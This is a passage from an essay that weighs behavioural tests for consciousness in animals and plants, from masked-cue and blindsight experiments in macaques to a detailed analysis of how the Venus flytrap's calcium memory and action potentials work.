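3. The best explanation is that the animal also perceives the stimulus consciously in one case and unconsciously in the other.
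4. So the animal is probably conscious.

The argument uses reports only to interpret the human results, so the animal never has to report anything. Opposite effects are the most useful, because a briefer stimulus usually has a weaker effect anyway.

### A star on the wrong side

In 2021 Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues published *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, a paper on seven experiments with 145 people and four rhesus macaques.

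*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which 36 people guessed which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star first appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The star either stayed long enough for people to see it easily or disappeared behind a mask after 17 or 33 milliseconds, in which case they said they had not seen it. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the other chest. With the masked star, they scored significantly below the 50 per cent expected if it had no effect on them, so it had evidently drawn them towards the wrong chest.

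The monkeys behaved the same way. They learned the rule when the star was visible. When it was masked, they chose correctly 43.5 per cent of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. Monkeys that were guessing would produce a result that extreme in about 2 of every 10,000 experiments.

A second task measured how quickly people and monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the opposite side from the star. For comparison, the researchers sometimes showed two stars, which gave no clue to where the target would be. Both species were faster after a single star than after two when the single star lasted 250 milliseconds, but slower when it lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds.

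A star that lasts 250 milliseconds is also a stronger signal, so it might be easier to learn about even if nobody experiences it. Ben-Haim's team checked this in people by telling some of them about the hidden stars partway through. Many then began to see the stars and did nearly as well as people shown the long ones, although the stars had not changed. In another version, people knew the rule from the start and had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse than chance when they didn't.

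The team couldn't tell the monkeys about the hidden stars, so, as Crump and Birch point out, it implicitly argued by analogy that if signal strength doesn't explain the human results, it probably doesn't explain the results of such close relatives either. I find that persuasive for macaques, but most people who accept it will already have thought macaques were conscious. It would be much less persuasive for bees.

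Human studies with similar cues also show how easily such a test can go wrong. In *To look or not to look*, people could locate 16-millisecond cues better than chance, so they may have been partly aware of them. In *Dissociating the capture of attention from saccade activation by subliminal abrupt onsets*, hidden and visible cues affected eye movements differently. But in the trials with hidden cues, something else also appeared suddenly on the opposite side of the screen, which might have caused the difference.

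### What the monkeys' two patterns show

Yale's summary, *Monkeys experience the visual world the same way people do* (2021), concludes that monkeys have two levels of processing, one of which "must be conscious". That conclusion is too strong, since Ben-Haim and colleagues themselves allow that this level might be only "a similarly characterized processing mode".

*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (Gutfreund, 2024) describes what such a mode could be. A sudden flash attracts an animal's attention by reflex. The animal can learn to override the reflex and look the other way only if the flash is noticeable enough to enter working memory. This explanation doesn't refer to experience. An engineer could probably build a camera with a fast circuit that turned it towards any flash and a slower circuit that learned to turn it away, but only from flashes lasting at least a tenth of a second.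 The camera would behave like the animal in both respects, but hardly anyone would think it was conscious.

A macaque is far more like a person than the camera is, so its behaviour may well have the same cause as a person's. But much of the case for the macaque's consciousness then comes from its similarity to people, which was known before the experiment.

Gutfreund also calls the argument circular, because only human reports connect the two patterns with consciousness. The test was supposed to show whether an animal that responds like a person also has similar experiences. I don't think the argument is strictly circular, because it doesn't assume that monkeys are conscious, and they could have failed to show the two patterns. But it extends a finding about people to another species, and the experiment alone can't justify that step.

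The psychologist Robert Hampton makes two further objections in *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021). Ben-Haim's team called its result a double dissociation, which psychologists often treat as the best evidence that two mental systems are separate. Hampton replies that a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour. For example, damage to the temporal lobes impairs memories that people experience consciously, while damage to the basal ganglia impairs kinds of memory that are often unconscious. Ben-Haim's team varied only how long it showed the star and measured only one kind of behaviour.

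Hampton also objects that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should require consciousness when people can learn grammar and complex movements without it. People did better once they knew about the hidden stars, which is evidence that awareness helped but doesn't show why.

### Monkeys that treat a light as a blank

Ben-Haim's team changed only the stimulus, whereas older experiments altered the brain. In the 1960s Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey called Helen. Nicholas Humphrey, then his doctoral student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that she seemed completely blind when he met her a year later. He sat with her and offered her treats, and within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But nobody could tell from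 her behavior whether she had any visual experience.

In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tried to find out by testing monkeys that had lost this part of the cortex on one side only, so that normal vision in one half of the visual field could be compared with vision in the other. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, a light flashed briefly in a corner of a touchscreen and the monkey had to touch the place where it had been. The monkeys did this correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even on their impaired side. In the second, some trials had no flash, and on those the monkey had to touch a large white square instead. When a light flashed on the impaired side, the monkeys touched the white square, as if nothing had appeared. In a follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), all three monkeys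 did this even though the light was bright enough to see normally.

This looks very like human blindsight. If the monkeys lost visual experience on one side, they presumably still had it on the other.

Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, object that the task with the white square has an extra rule to remember. This might have made the monkeys concentrate more narrowly and miss lights they would have consciously seen in the simpler task. Allen-Hermanson agrees that Cowey and Stoerig had not ruled this out, though he doubts that damage to the visual cortex would cause problems with working memory. He proposes giving monkeys two tasks with the same stimulus.

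Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, gave two Japanese macaques two visual tasks. In the first, a target always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look at it. In the second, the target appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to keep looking at the centre of the screen when there was no target.

On their impaired side, the monkeys looked at the right place on 93.8 and 92.4 per cent of trials when a target always appeared. Some of those correct responses must have been lucky guesses. A monkey that is right 93.8 per cent of the time has probably located the target on about 87.6 per cent of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. So when the target appeared on only some trials, the first monkey should have looked at it about 87.6 per cent of the times it appeared, and the second about 84.8 per cent. They did so 50.6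 and 58.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers then showed very faint targets on the monkeys' healthy side. If any weak signal produced the same gap, these targets should have produced it too, but both monkeys did at least as well as expected. This also makes Kelly and Mole's explanation less likely, since the extra rule applied on the healthy side as well. Kelly and Mole could still say that narrowed attention harms an impaired field more than a healthy one.

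The monkeys were working for juice, so they might have kept still because it was the safer choice, rather than to report that they saw nothing. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied how often the target appeared and separated the monkeys' ability to detect it from their readiness to look, and the gap remained. But the monkeys could detect the target's presence better than chance, as the blindsight patient G.Y. can. They may have had faint visual experiences, as Ian Phillips suggests people with blindsight do.

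*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* reports another difference between the two sides. Monkeys searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue signaled when they had found it. When the cue appeared on the healthy side, they stopped searching. When it appeared on the impaired side, it still helped them learn where the area was, but they kept searching, as if unsure they had found it.

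These results, together with the close similarity between monkey and human brains, are good evidence that the monkeys lost much the same thing as people with blindsight. The method is of little use for bees, though, because they have no visual cortex to remove.

### How to know that a mask has worked

An experimenter who masks a picture can ask people whether they saw it, but can't ask a bee. Birch proposes testing whether the same mask stops a cluster of abilities that may depend on awareness: trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and learning across senses. If a mask stops trace conditioning in bees, the experimenter checks whether it also stops the other two while leaving simpler abilities, such as delay conditioning, intact. If it does, Birch argues, the results support both the claim that the mask removed awareness and the claim that the cluster depends on awareness.

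Using the mask to identify the conscious abilities, and the abilities to show that the mask worked, need not be circular, because two claims can support each other without either being taken for granted. Someone unsure of two crossing answers in a crossword becomes more confident of both on finding that they share a letter, since the letters might not have matched. Birch's prediction could also fail, either because the mask stops trace conditioning but not reversal learning, or because it stops simple learning as well.

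If the prediction came true, it would be good evidence that one process in the bee supports all these abilities and that the mask interferes with it. Calling that process consciousness would still depend on the facilitation hypothesis.

I think a bigger worry than circularity is that the abilities on Birch's list are harder than the ones the mask is supposed to spare. Anything that weakens a signal will probably disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones. An experimenter could reduce this problem by making the easy tasks harder, for example with colours that are difficult to tell apart, until the animal does equally badly on both kinds of task without a mask.

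Crump and Birch suggest another remedy, which is to lengthen the stimulus little by little and look for a sudden improvement in performance, at 50 milliseconds, for example. If the signal were only getting stronger, harder tasks should need longer stimuli than easier ones. If several very different tasks all improved suddenly at 50 milliseconds, a single switch would be a better explanation. Crump and Birch think this would be convincing even for bees, crabs or octopuses. It would convince me that the animal had two modes of perception, but a sceptic could still say that the switch was just the point at which the stimulus entered working memory.

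### Tests in other animals

Researchers already have versions of most of the tasks for bees. Birch describes honeybees that learned to expect sugar about five seconds after a smell, although nobody showed that they had learned how long the gap was. Bees can also learn a reversal between two colours in fewer than 100 trials. Bumblebees that had learned to associate a cross-shaped pattern of scent with a reward later preferred cross-shaped pictures. But there seems to be no published study of whether masking affects the whole set of tasks.

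Masks seem to work on mice. In 2024 Samuel Gale and colleagues trained mice to report which side of a screen a brief pattern had appeared on. The mice did much worse when other patterns came right after it, and people who did a similar task said the first pattern became harder to see. This shows that a mask can disrupt a mouse's perception, but not that the masked pattern still affected the mouse the way unseen pictures affect people.

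Crows are the best-known case among birds. In a 2020 study, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal whether a very faint stimulus had appeared. The crows sometimes missed it, and the activity of certain neurons predicted whether a crow would report a given stimulus or miss it. The researchers concluded that they had found a neural correlate of the crow's visual experience. Gutfreund replies that any animal that decides between "yes" and "no" must have some brain activity that differs between the two answers, whether or not it experiences anything. The experiment also didn't test whether a stimulus that the crow missed could still influence its behavior, so it provided no evidence of unconscious perception.

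### Masking an electric sense

Nobody seems to have tried this kind of test on an electric sense, so this design is only an illustration. An electric fish waits in a dark tank in front of two gates, with an object beside each. The experimenter can change how well either object conducts electricity. One object changes first, then both change sharply at once, which masks the first change. Food is always behind the gate next to the object that did *not* change first.

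The experimenter would have to time the cue in pulses, because the fish gets an electric image only when it emits a pulse. The equipment would detect each pulse and change the object for either one pulse or ten. Ten pulses last 1 to 3.5 seconds at the fish's resting rate, but a seventh of a second at 70 pulses a second.

If the fish were like the monkeys, it would learn to choose the correct gate after ten-pulse cues, but one-pulse cues would draw it to the wrong gate more often than chance. This assumes that a changing object attracts the fish, which the experimenter would need to check first. The same mask should follow both kinds of cue, to avoid the problem in the human study of eye movements.

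The hardest part is that people have no electric sense, so experimenters cannot first use human reports to find the two patterns in electroreception. They would have to take the patterns from a sense that people do have, such as vision, and test the fish's vision as well. If masking a light affected the fish's abilities as it does in people, and masking an electric cue affected them in the same way, the comparison with people would be more convincing. If the fish showed both patterns only for lights, it might see consciously and sense electricity unconsciously.

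### When the two patterns don't appear

If the one-pulse cue had no effect, the fish probably didn't detect it, and we would learn nothing about consciousness. If the fish couldn't learn even from ten-pulse cues, the task might not suit it. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, warn that animals may do badly in laboratory tasks because the tasks are stressful or irrelevant to them.

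The fish might also respond to both cues in the same way. This result would fit an animal that perceives everything unconsciously, and Allen-Hermanson suggests that some animals may be "naturally blindsighted" in this way. But it would also fit an animal that perceives everything consciously, or one for which both cues were long enough to perceive consciously.

The strongest evidence against consciousness would be that the fish had all the abilities on Birch's list but every mask disrupted them separately, with no sign that they switch on and off together. If this held up across several senses and many kinds of mask, the fish would probably lack anything that works like human consciousness, though it might still have a kind that works differently.

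### The same demand for plants

In *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*, Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023) argue that anyone who wants to show that a plant is conscious should first find a way to separate its conscious processing from its unconscious processing. They argue that a plant's cognitive abilities are not reliable evidence by themselves, and that plants can't report anything. They were responding to a claim that some plant behaviour involves sentience, but their argument is about consciousness in general.

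They give two reasons. The first is that major theories, including global workspace theory, explain consciousness by contrasting it with unconscious processing. In higher-order theories, for example, the brain's representation of a bottle is unconscious until another representation is about it, roughly "I am now seeing a bottle". The second, practical reason is that researchers have learned much of what they know about human consciousness by comparing what people do with and without awareness.

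The argument makes it sensible to look for a dissociation between conscious and unconscious perception, but it doesn't show that every conscious creature must have one. The theories cited to support it describe human brains, and a simple organism might have a few experiences and no unconscious perception to compare them with. It would fail the test although it was conscious. Still, requiring a dissociation as proof seems fair, because otherwise almost any clever response could count as evidence.

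Ivanchei and colleagues suggest comparing stimuli that affect only one part of a plant with stimuli that make a larger part move in a coordinated way. I doubt this is the right contrast. Sleepwalkers coordinate their whole bodies, apparently without consciousness, and a person can be fully conscious of a pinprick that makes only one finger twitch. In a plant, the effects of a stronger stimulus might simply spread further. A closer parallel to the monkey experiment would be a plant learning to reverse its usual reaction to a signal, but going back to the usual reaction when the signal was too brief.

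## The Venus flytrap put through the tests

Few people believe that the Venus flytrap is conscious, so researchers can use it as a negative control, a case they assume lacks consciousness, to check whether a test gives false positives. It is a more demanding control than a stone because it has a delicate organ of touch, fires action potentials, and responds to a touch differently depending on whether it was touched half a minute earlier. Biologists also understand much of how it works, so we can compare how clever its behaviour looks with what causes it.

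### From a touch to a pulse

The trap is the upper part of a leaf. Its two lobes fold together along the midrib, and there are usually six sensory hairs on their inner surfaces. Iosip, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *The Venus flytrap trigger hair–specific potassium channel KDM1...*, describe each hair as a stiff lever about 1.5 mm long on a base a tenth of that height. The hair narrows sharply where the lever meets the base, and a single ring of as few as 50 sensory cells surrounds it there. When an insect pushes the lever, the hair bends at this point and strains the cells. A bend of 2.9 degrees can fire an action potential, and a 3-milligram mosquito can cause one in a small trap. Pressing on the leaf itself can also fire an action potential, but it takes more than a thousand times the force.

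The strain opens channels in the cells' membranes, and electric charge builds up. This charge, the receptor potential, depends on how far and how fast the hair bends, and it soon drains away. If it reaches a threshold before it drains, the cell fires an action potential, a pulse that does not get bigger with a harder push.

*The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) describes how ions produce the pulse. At rest, the inside of a trap cell is about 120 millivolts more negative than the outside. Calcium enters and triggers the release of more calcium from a store within the cell. Negatively charged ions then rush out, which raises the voltage towards zero. Outflowing potassium and a pump that expels protons bring it down again. Some of these steps are still proposals, based on which genes are active in the trap and on computer models. The pulse spreads over the whole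 trap, and a wave of calcium travels at the same speed.

### A memory made of calcium

The trap stays open after one pulse but shuts if a second follows within about 30 seconds, so the plant must retain some trace of the first. In 1988 Dieter Hodick and Andreas Sievers, at the University of Bonn, suggested that the trace was calcium, but they could not measure calcium inside the cells without damaging them.

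The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Memory of the Venus flytrap* (2020) describes how Hiraku Suda, Mitsuyasu Hasebe and colleagues tracked calcium in the plant's leaves. After two and a half years of failed attempts, Suda gave flytraps a gene for a protein that glows green when it binds calcium. The team then touched a single hair with a needle. Calcium rose after the first touch and gradually fell. A second touch raised it further, and the trap closed only if the level passed a threshold. If the second touch came more than about 30 seconds after the first, too little calcium remained for the level to reach that threshold.

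To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each pulse adds 10 units of calcium, half of the calcium disappears every 30 seconds, and the trap shuts at 15 units. If the second pulse comes *t* seconds after the first, the level reaches 10 × 2^(−*t*/30) + 10.

| Gap between pulses | Left from the first pulse | Level after the second | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.9 | 17.9 | Shuts |
| 30 seconds | 5.0 | 15.0 | Just shuts |
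| 45 seconds | 3.5 | 13.5 | Stays open |
| 60 seconds | 2.5 | 12.5 | Stays open |

A kettle has this kind of memory. If someone switches it on twice, for a minute each, the water may boil the second time, but only if it has not cooled too much in between.

In this example, the flytrap keeps a running total that falls between pulses, rather than counting touches as people often say. Three pulses 40 seconds apart would shut the trap even though no two came within 30 seconds of each other, because the level would reach about 14 after the second and 15.5 after the third. Suda's team found that some leaves that stayed open after a second touch closed after a third. The team also saw calcium rise two or three times in untouched leaves after putting the base of the leaf stalk in water, and these leaves closed too. So the calcium level seems to matter more than the number of touches.

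Burri and colleagues built a computer model of the same general kind, with electric charge in place of calcium. Each pulse adds 6 units, the trap shuts at 10, and the charge falls by about 63 per cent every 39.7 seconds. With those settings, the second pulse would have to arrive within about 16 seconds of the first, rather than the usual 30. Lowering the threshold to 8.8 would restore the 30-second limit. Their experiments spaced the paired touches only one second apart, so they hardly tested how long the memory lasts.

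This memory differs from the one trace conditioning requires. The flytrap doesn't learn a link between two stimuli, and it can respond to two touches the first time it receives them. It also doesn't really have to bridge a gap between the touches, because the calcium from the first is still there when the second arrives.

### What the later pulses do

An insect that struggles in the closed trap keeps hitting the hairs. According to Hedrich and Kreuzer, the third to fifth pulses start the production of jasmonic acid, a hormone that many other plants use to defend themselves against insects. The hormone's level rises within 15 minutes. Iosip and colleagues report that more than five pulses switch on genes for digestive enzymes and for proteins that take up nutrients. If no further pulses come, the trap can reopen early.

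This arrangement suits the plant because a raindrop or falling twig will seldom touch the hairs twice in quick succession, and the plant doesn't waste enzymes on an empty trap. Natural selection could favour such thresholds without the plant expecting anything or waiting for confirmation. Biologists still don't know exactly how the thresholds work. The University of Würzburg's *How the Venus flytrap counts* says it is still unclear whether the cells that respond to the first two pulses also respond to the third and fourth.

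### One touch can be enough

The two-touch rule depends on each touch firing one pulse. Burri and colleagues tested this with a small robot that could bend a hair at a chosen speed and measure the force. Quick touches followed the rule if they bent the hair far enough, typically by about 10 degrees. Two slightly weaker touches could together fire only one pulse, which left the trap open. Iosip and colleagues give a smaller angle of 2.9 degrees, perhaps because the calibration differed or the plants were not equally well watered.

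Surprisingly, a single slower bend, at between about 0.03 and 4 radians per second (2 to 230 degrees per second), could fire two pulses and shut the trap. The second pulse came either as the hair bent or as it returned. At these speeds, the receptor potential stayed high long enough to trigger a second pulse. In a very quick touch it didn't stay high long enough, and in a very slow one it faded before reaching the threshold.

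The robot held hairs bent for 30 seconds in 11 traps, and none closed, because each hair fired once and then stopped. Burri's team suggests that responding to slow bending might help the plant catch slugs, snails or larvae, but calls this speculation.

The trap therefore responds to pulses, however many touches produced them. The charge in the sensory cells explains why a slow visitor triggers it with one contact and a fast one only with two. This explanation doesn't require the plant to judge whether a visitor is worth catching, although someone who saw only the touches might think it had.

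### Heat, a mutant and a disputed channel

Heat can fire the pulses, as touch does. Hedrich and Kreuzer describe an experiment in which researchers quickly heated traps from 20°C to above 55°C. The first pulse came at 37°C and the second at 55°C, and then the trap shut. A slow rise, like that of a hot summer day, fired no pulses. The plant grows in the Carolinas, where wildfires are common, and the researchers speculate that the response protects the hairs from an approaching fire. According to *Shapeshifting in the Venus flytrap (Dionaea muscipula)*, some chemicals can close the trap too.

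Heat and touch produce the same pulse, so the pulse alone doesn't show which one caused it. A wound causes a short burst of pulses, then a slower calcium wave that reaches parts of the leaf a touch signal doesn't. Jasmonic acid then takes one to three hours to rise, rather than the 15 minutes it takes after touch. The plant's response to touch, however, carries very little detail about what touched it.

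A mutant shows that the pulses are not enough by themselves. The Würzburg researchers got it from the horticulturist Matthias Maier and named it DYSCALCULIA, after the human difficulty with numbers. Its hairs fire normal pulses when touched, but two pulses don't shut the trap, and further ones produce less jasmonic acid than normal. Wounding the trap produces no extra jasmonic acid, although wounding the leaf stalk has the normal effect. The fault seems to be in the trap's machinery for responding to calcium.

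A broken link in a chemical chain accounts for everything missing in the mutant. The mutant may look a little like a person with blindsight, since it detects something and fails to make normal use of it, but the evidence for blindsight comes mainly from what people report. The mutant is also a reason not to treat electrical activity as a sign of a mind, because anyone who recorded only the pulses would have thought this plant was normal.

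Laboratories disagree about which channel in the sensory cells responds to the strain. The biologist Carl Procko and his colleagues identified candidates in *Stretch-activated ion channels identified in the touch-sensitive structures of carnivorous Droseraceae plants*. They later disabled the genes for two of them, FLYCATCHER 1 and 2, and found that bending a hair still shut the trap about as well as before. The altered plants differed only in their response to ultrasound, and Hedrich and Kreuzer object that ultrasound excites the whole trap without involving the hairs.

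According to Hedrich and Kreuzer, Masatsugu Toyota's laboratory in Japan found instead that the plant needs the channel FLYCATCHER 1, which Toyota's group calls DmMSL10, to fire the pulse and close the trap. The Japanese science agency JST describes a weaker effect. When ants walked on plants without the channel, the long-distance calcium signal was less likely to occur, and the plants tended to catch fewer ants. Plantae's *MSL10 and the Prey* also calls the channel a high-sensitivity sensor. Perhaps the plant needs it to detect the faint touch of an ant, while other channels can respond to a firm push. If so, both laboratories could be largely right. Resolving the disagreement would explain how the plant detects a faint touch, but it would not show whether the plant feels it.

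### The trap as a three-state machine

Baravalle (2024), in *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*, describes the trap as a finite automaton. This is an imaginary machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to what it receives. The flytrap's machine receives only two symbols. A 1 stands for a pulse, and a 0 can stand for 30 seconds without one. It needs three states, here called open, primed and shut:

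| Present state | After 0 (no pulse) | After 1 (a pulse) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Primed |
| Primed | Open | Shut |
| Shut | Shut | Shut |

Given the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine becomes primed, returns to open, becomes primed again and shuts. Real traps reopen, but Baravalle models only the snap. The same method produces a two-state machine for the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaflets after a single stimulus. The waterwheel plant, *Aldrovanda*, an aquatic relative of the flytrap with a similar trap, also seems to close after one pulse.

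Linguists use a ranking of such machines to compare the complexity of the patterns different animals can recognise. The simplest machines look for one fixed run of symbols. More powerful ones can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and the next level up can also count up to some number. Baravalle puts *Mimosa* in the lowest class and the flytrap among those that can count.

The second placing is doubtful. By Baravalle's own description, a machine of the simplest class accepts any sequence that contains a particular run, and "11" is such a run. A machine that detects "11" would shut the trap at the right moments without counting. The later pulses are better evidence of counting, because the plant responds differently after two, three and more than five. A machine with seven states, one for each number of pulses from zero to five and one for anything higher, could account for the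 plant's behaviour throughout the hunt.

Seven states would still be very few, but the more important limit is that the table does not change. Learning would mean rewriting it. For example, a plant that often received two touches followed by no food might come to require three. Baravalle mentions that the number of pulses needed to shut a trap varies with outside conditions, but this doesn't require learning, just as a thermostat can behave differently in summer and winter without learning anything.

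The model also oversimplifies the plant. The three-state machine resets completely 30 seconds after a pulse, whereas calcium fades gradually. Burri's team cites older experiments in which five or more touches, two minutes apart, made traps move slowly or close partway, while the machine would have stayed open.

Baravalle concludes that none of these plants can recognise the order of signals, an ability he connects with a primitive kind of prediction. This may be slightly unfair to the flytrap, because a plant that receives only one kind of pulse has little order to recognise. He suggests testing whether plants respond differently to electrical signals of different voltages, which would allow more complicated sequences. Passing such a test would not show that a plant thinks. As he says, if the complexity of a machine were enough for cognition, a calculator would be a cognitive agent. Even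 if a plant were shown to think, it would take a further argument to show that it is conscious.

### Sundews and drops of water

The sundew, a relative of the flytrap, catches insects on sticky tentacles. Baravalle treats it as no more complex than *Aldrovanda* in how its tentacles close, though he allows that its digestion may depend on the number of pulses. Pavlovič, Vrobel and Tarkowski (2023) give reason to doubt his view of the tentacles. They write in *Water Cannot Activate Traps of the Carnivorous Sundew Plant Drosera capensis* that a tentacle needs a series of pulses before it bends, and that it bends more after more pulses. If that is right, the sundew also adds up its pulses, and its response, unlike the flytrap's snap, comes in degrees.

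The team was following up an observation by Charles Darwin, who found that a scrap of human hair could make a sundew's tentacles bend but a much heavier drop of water hardly could. A tentacle fired an average of 22 pulses when touched with something solid and 7 when touched with a drop of water. The counts ranged from 1 to 87 for solid touch and from 0 to 49 for water, and contact with the electrode may have caused some of the pulses attributed to water.

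The difference was clearer in jasmonic acid levels. Water drops only doubled them, which could have been chance, while polystyrene balls weighing a tenth as much raised them 13-fold. Live fruit flies raised them 220-fold, probably because they supplied both movement and chemicals.

The sundew distinguishes rain from prey well. One reason seems to be that water often makes the inside of the cell more negative, which makes a pulse less likely. Nothing in the sundew's behaviour suggests that it ever felt the rain and then ignored it, the way a person usually hears traffic noise before learning to ignore it.

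### Flytraps under ether

Ether, once the standard anaesthetic for surgery, stops a flytrap from closing, as Darwin noticed in the 1870s. The plant recovers within minutes after the vapour has gone. Pavlovič (2024), in *Touch, light, wounding*, reviews the modern experiments, several of which used the glowing plants that Suda developed. When researchers bend a hair under ether, the plant still detects the touch and calcium rises in the base of the hair, but neither the calcium wave nor the pulse spreads into the lobes.

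A touch that is too weak has a similar effect even without ether. In *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, a small bend raised calcium only in the strained part of the hair's base, while a larger bend raised it throughout the base, and the signal then spread across the trap. Ether probably interferes with the channel GLR3.6, which seems to help the signal leave the hair. This channel belongs to the same broad family as the glutamate receptors that carry signals between nerve cells in animals.

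Some plant scientists, including František Baluška, take the effects of anaesthetics as evidence that plants are conscious. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. General anaesthetics remove consciousness in people, who then stop responding to what happens around them.
2. The same substances stop plants from responding.
3. The best explanation is that they remove something like consciousness in plants too.
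4. So plants are probably conscious when nobody has anaesthetised them.

Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, dispute the third step. General anaesthetics affect ion channels, cell membranes and the internal scaffolding of cells, and probably the structures that supply cells with energy. Almost every organism has most of these, including organisms that hardly anyone thinks are conscious. Disrupting them would be enough to stop a flytrap from closing, so there is no need to suppose that the plant was conscious beforehand.

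In people, anaesthetics disrupt the coordination between neurons in particular brain areas rather than simply silencing the brain. Draguhn and colleagues think this is how the drugs end consciousness. As far as anyone knows, the flytrap has no such coordinated activity to disrupt. Draguhn and colleagues add that nobody would conclude plants had been depressed if they reacted to antidepressants.

Pavlovič describes a 1984 experiment in which Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that general anaesthetics act on luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, even without a membrane or cell. The more potent the anaesthetic, the more it affects the protein. Sensitivity to anaesthetics can't be a sign of consciousness if a purified protein has it.

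Whether a drug stops a plant from moving depends on which molecules the drug can act on, and bears little relation to whether it removes consciousness in people. Ketamine makes people unconscious but does not stop a flytrap from closing. Pavlovič attributes this to plant glutamate receptors lacking two of the building blocks that ketamine binds to in the human receptor. Lidocaine, which dentists use to numb a tooth while the patient stays awake, immobilises *Mimosa* but not the flytrap.

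If plants are conscious, they might lose consciousness by a different chemical route than humans do. But then a drug's effect on humans would no longer be a guide to its effect on plants. A plant's immobility doesn't show that it has lost consciousness either, because a patient given only a muscle relaxant would also lie still while awake.

Ether has many other effects on plants, so it is a poor tool for switching off one process at a time. In the small weed *Arabidopsis*, it changes the activity of more than half of about 21,500 genes, in a pattern that partly resembles the response to heat. Ether can even make a flytrap close if it evaporates directly underneath the trap.

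Baluška also argues that stressed plants produce anaesthetic substances such as ethylene and divinyl ether, perhaps to relieve their own pain. Draguhn and colleagues accept that this may be worth testing. But the other roles of these substances don't suggest pain relief. Plants make ethylene throughout their lives to control growth and ageing, and divinyl ether seems to help them resist disease.

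The reply to the anaesthesia argument is convincing, but it removes only one reason to believe that plants are conscious. Draguhn and colleagues go further and conclude that plants are not conscious, because they have no brain. The ether experiments cannot establish that conclusion, since any flytrap, conscious or not, would stop moving if the signal could not leave the hair.

### Scoring the flytrap

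The flytrap does well on the tests judged weak in earlier sections. It is very sensitive, has a short memory, and responds flexibly enough to avoid most false alarms. Researchers can explain each result by charge and calcium. Under Michael Tye's rule, that explanation means we can't infer from the snap that the plant has an experience, though it doesn't show that the plant feels nothing.

Most of the stronger tests have no result for the flytrap. A fair version of trace conditioning might pair a flash of light with two touches to a trigger hair a minute or more later. The flash would have to fire no pulse and leave calcium unchanged. After many pairings, the experimenter would give the flash, wait as before and touch the hair only once. If the trap shut, but stayed open after a single touch without the flash, the plant would have learned something that leftover calcium could not explain.

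The test for two patterns of processing needs care with this plant. A slow touch can shut the trap while a fast one leaves it open, because the result depends on how many pulses the touch fires. This might look like the opposite effects that long and brief signals had on monkeys, but the monkeys' pattern depended on a rule they had learned.

In the table, "untested" means no published experiment seems to have tested the flytrap for the feature, and "absent" means biologists have good reason to think the plant lacks it.

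| What to look for | What is known about the flytrap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensory detail** | | |
| Detecting faint stimuli | A bend of about 3 degrees can fire a pulse | Present |
| Telling stimuli apart | Wounding has its own signal, but touch and heat fire the same pulse | Present, but coarse |
| **Specific abilities** | | |
| Short-term memory | Lasts about 30 seconds, and calcium explains it | Present |
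| Trace conditioning | Responding to two touches involves no learning | Untested |
| Rapid reversal of a learned rule | Nobody has first shown that it can learn a rule | Untested |
| Learning to link two senses | Heat and touch might add up, but that would not be learning | Untested |
| Motivational trade-offs | The number of pulses needed varies with conditions, which is not enough | Untested |
| **Dissociation** | | |
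| Opposite effects of long and brief signals after learning | Slow and fast touches differ for a simpler reason | Untested |
| Several abilities that switch off together | Researchers would first have to find the abilities | Untested |
| **Mechanism** | | |
| Neurons, a midbrain or a cortex | It has none of them | Absent |
| Signals that go back and forth between parts | Electrical signals seem to travel one way only | Apparently absent |
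| A snap that charge and calcium cannot explain | Some molecular details are in dispute, but the outline is clear | Absent |

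## The case for and against consciousness in plants

Using the flytrap as a negative control assumes that plants aren't conscious, but a small group of botanists and philosophers rejects that assumption or thinks no one has justified it. Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who helped found experimental psychology, argued as early as 1848 that plants have feelings. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a paper from 2026, describes his observation that the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, reacts more slowly the more often someone touches it. Biologists still argue about what this means.

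### The argument from flexible behaviour

The most careful modern case comes from the philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, say that they aren't trying to prove that plants are conscious, only to stop people from ruling it out in advance. (They often write "sentience", but they mean experience of any kind, whether or not it feels good or bad.) Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

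1. Consciousness is a biological adaptation that plausibly helps organisms make flexible decisions.
2. Plants combine information from many sources, anticipate changes and perhaps learn.
3. Nobody has shown that only a nervous system can produce consciousness.
4. So scientists should take seriously the possibility that plants are conscious.

They have plenty of examples for the second premise. Dodder, a parasitic vine, finds its hosts partly by smell. It will grow towards either tomato or wheat, but prefers tomato, the more nutritious host, when it can reach both. *Arabidopsis* makes toxins in response to the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, and can tell these from the vibrations of wind or insect song.

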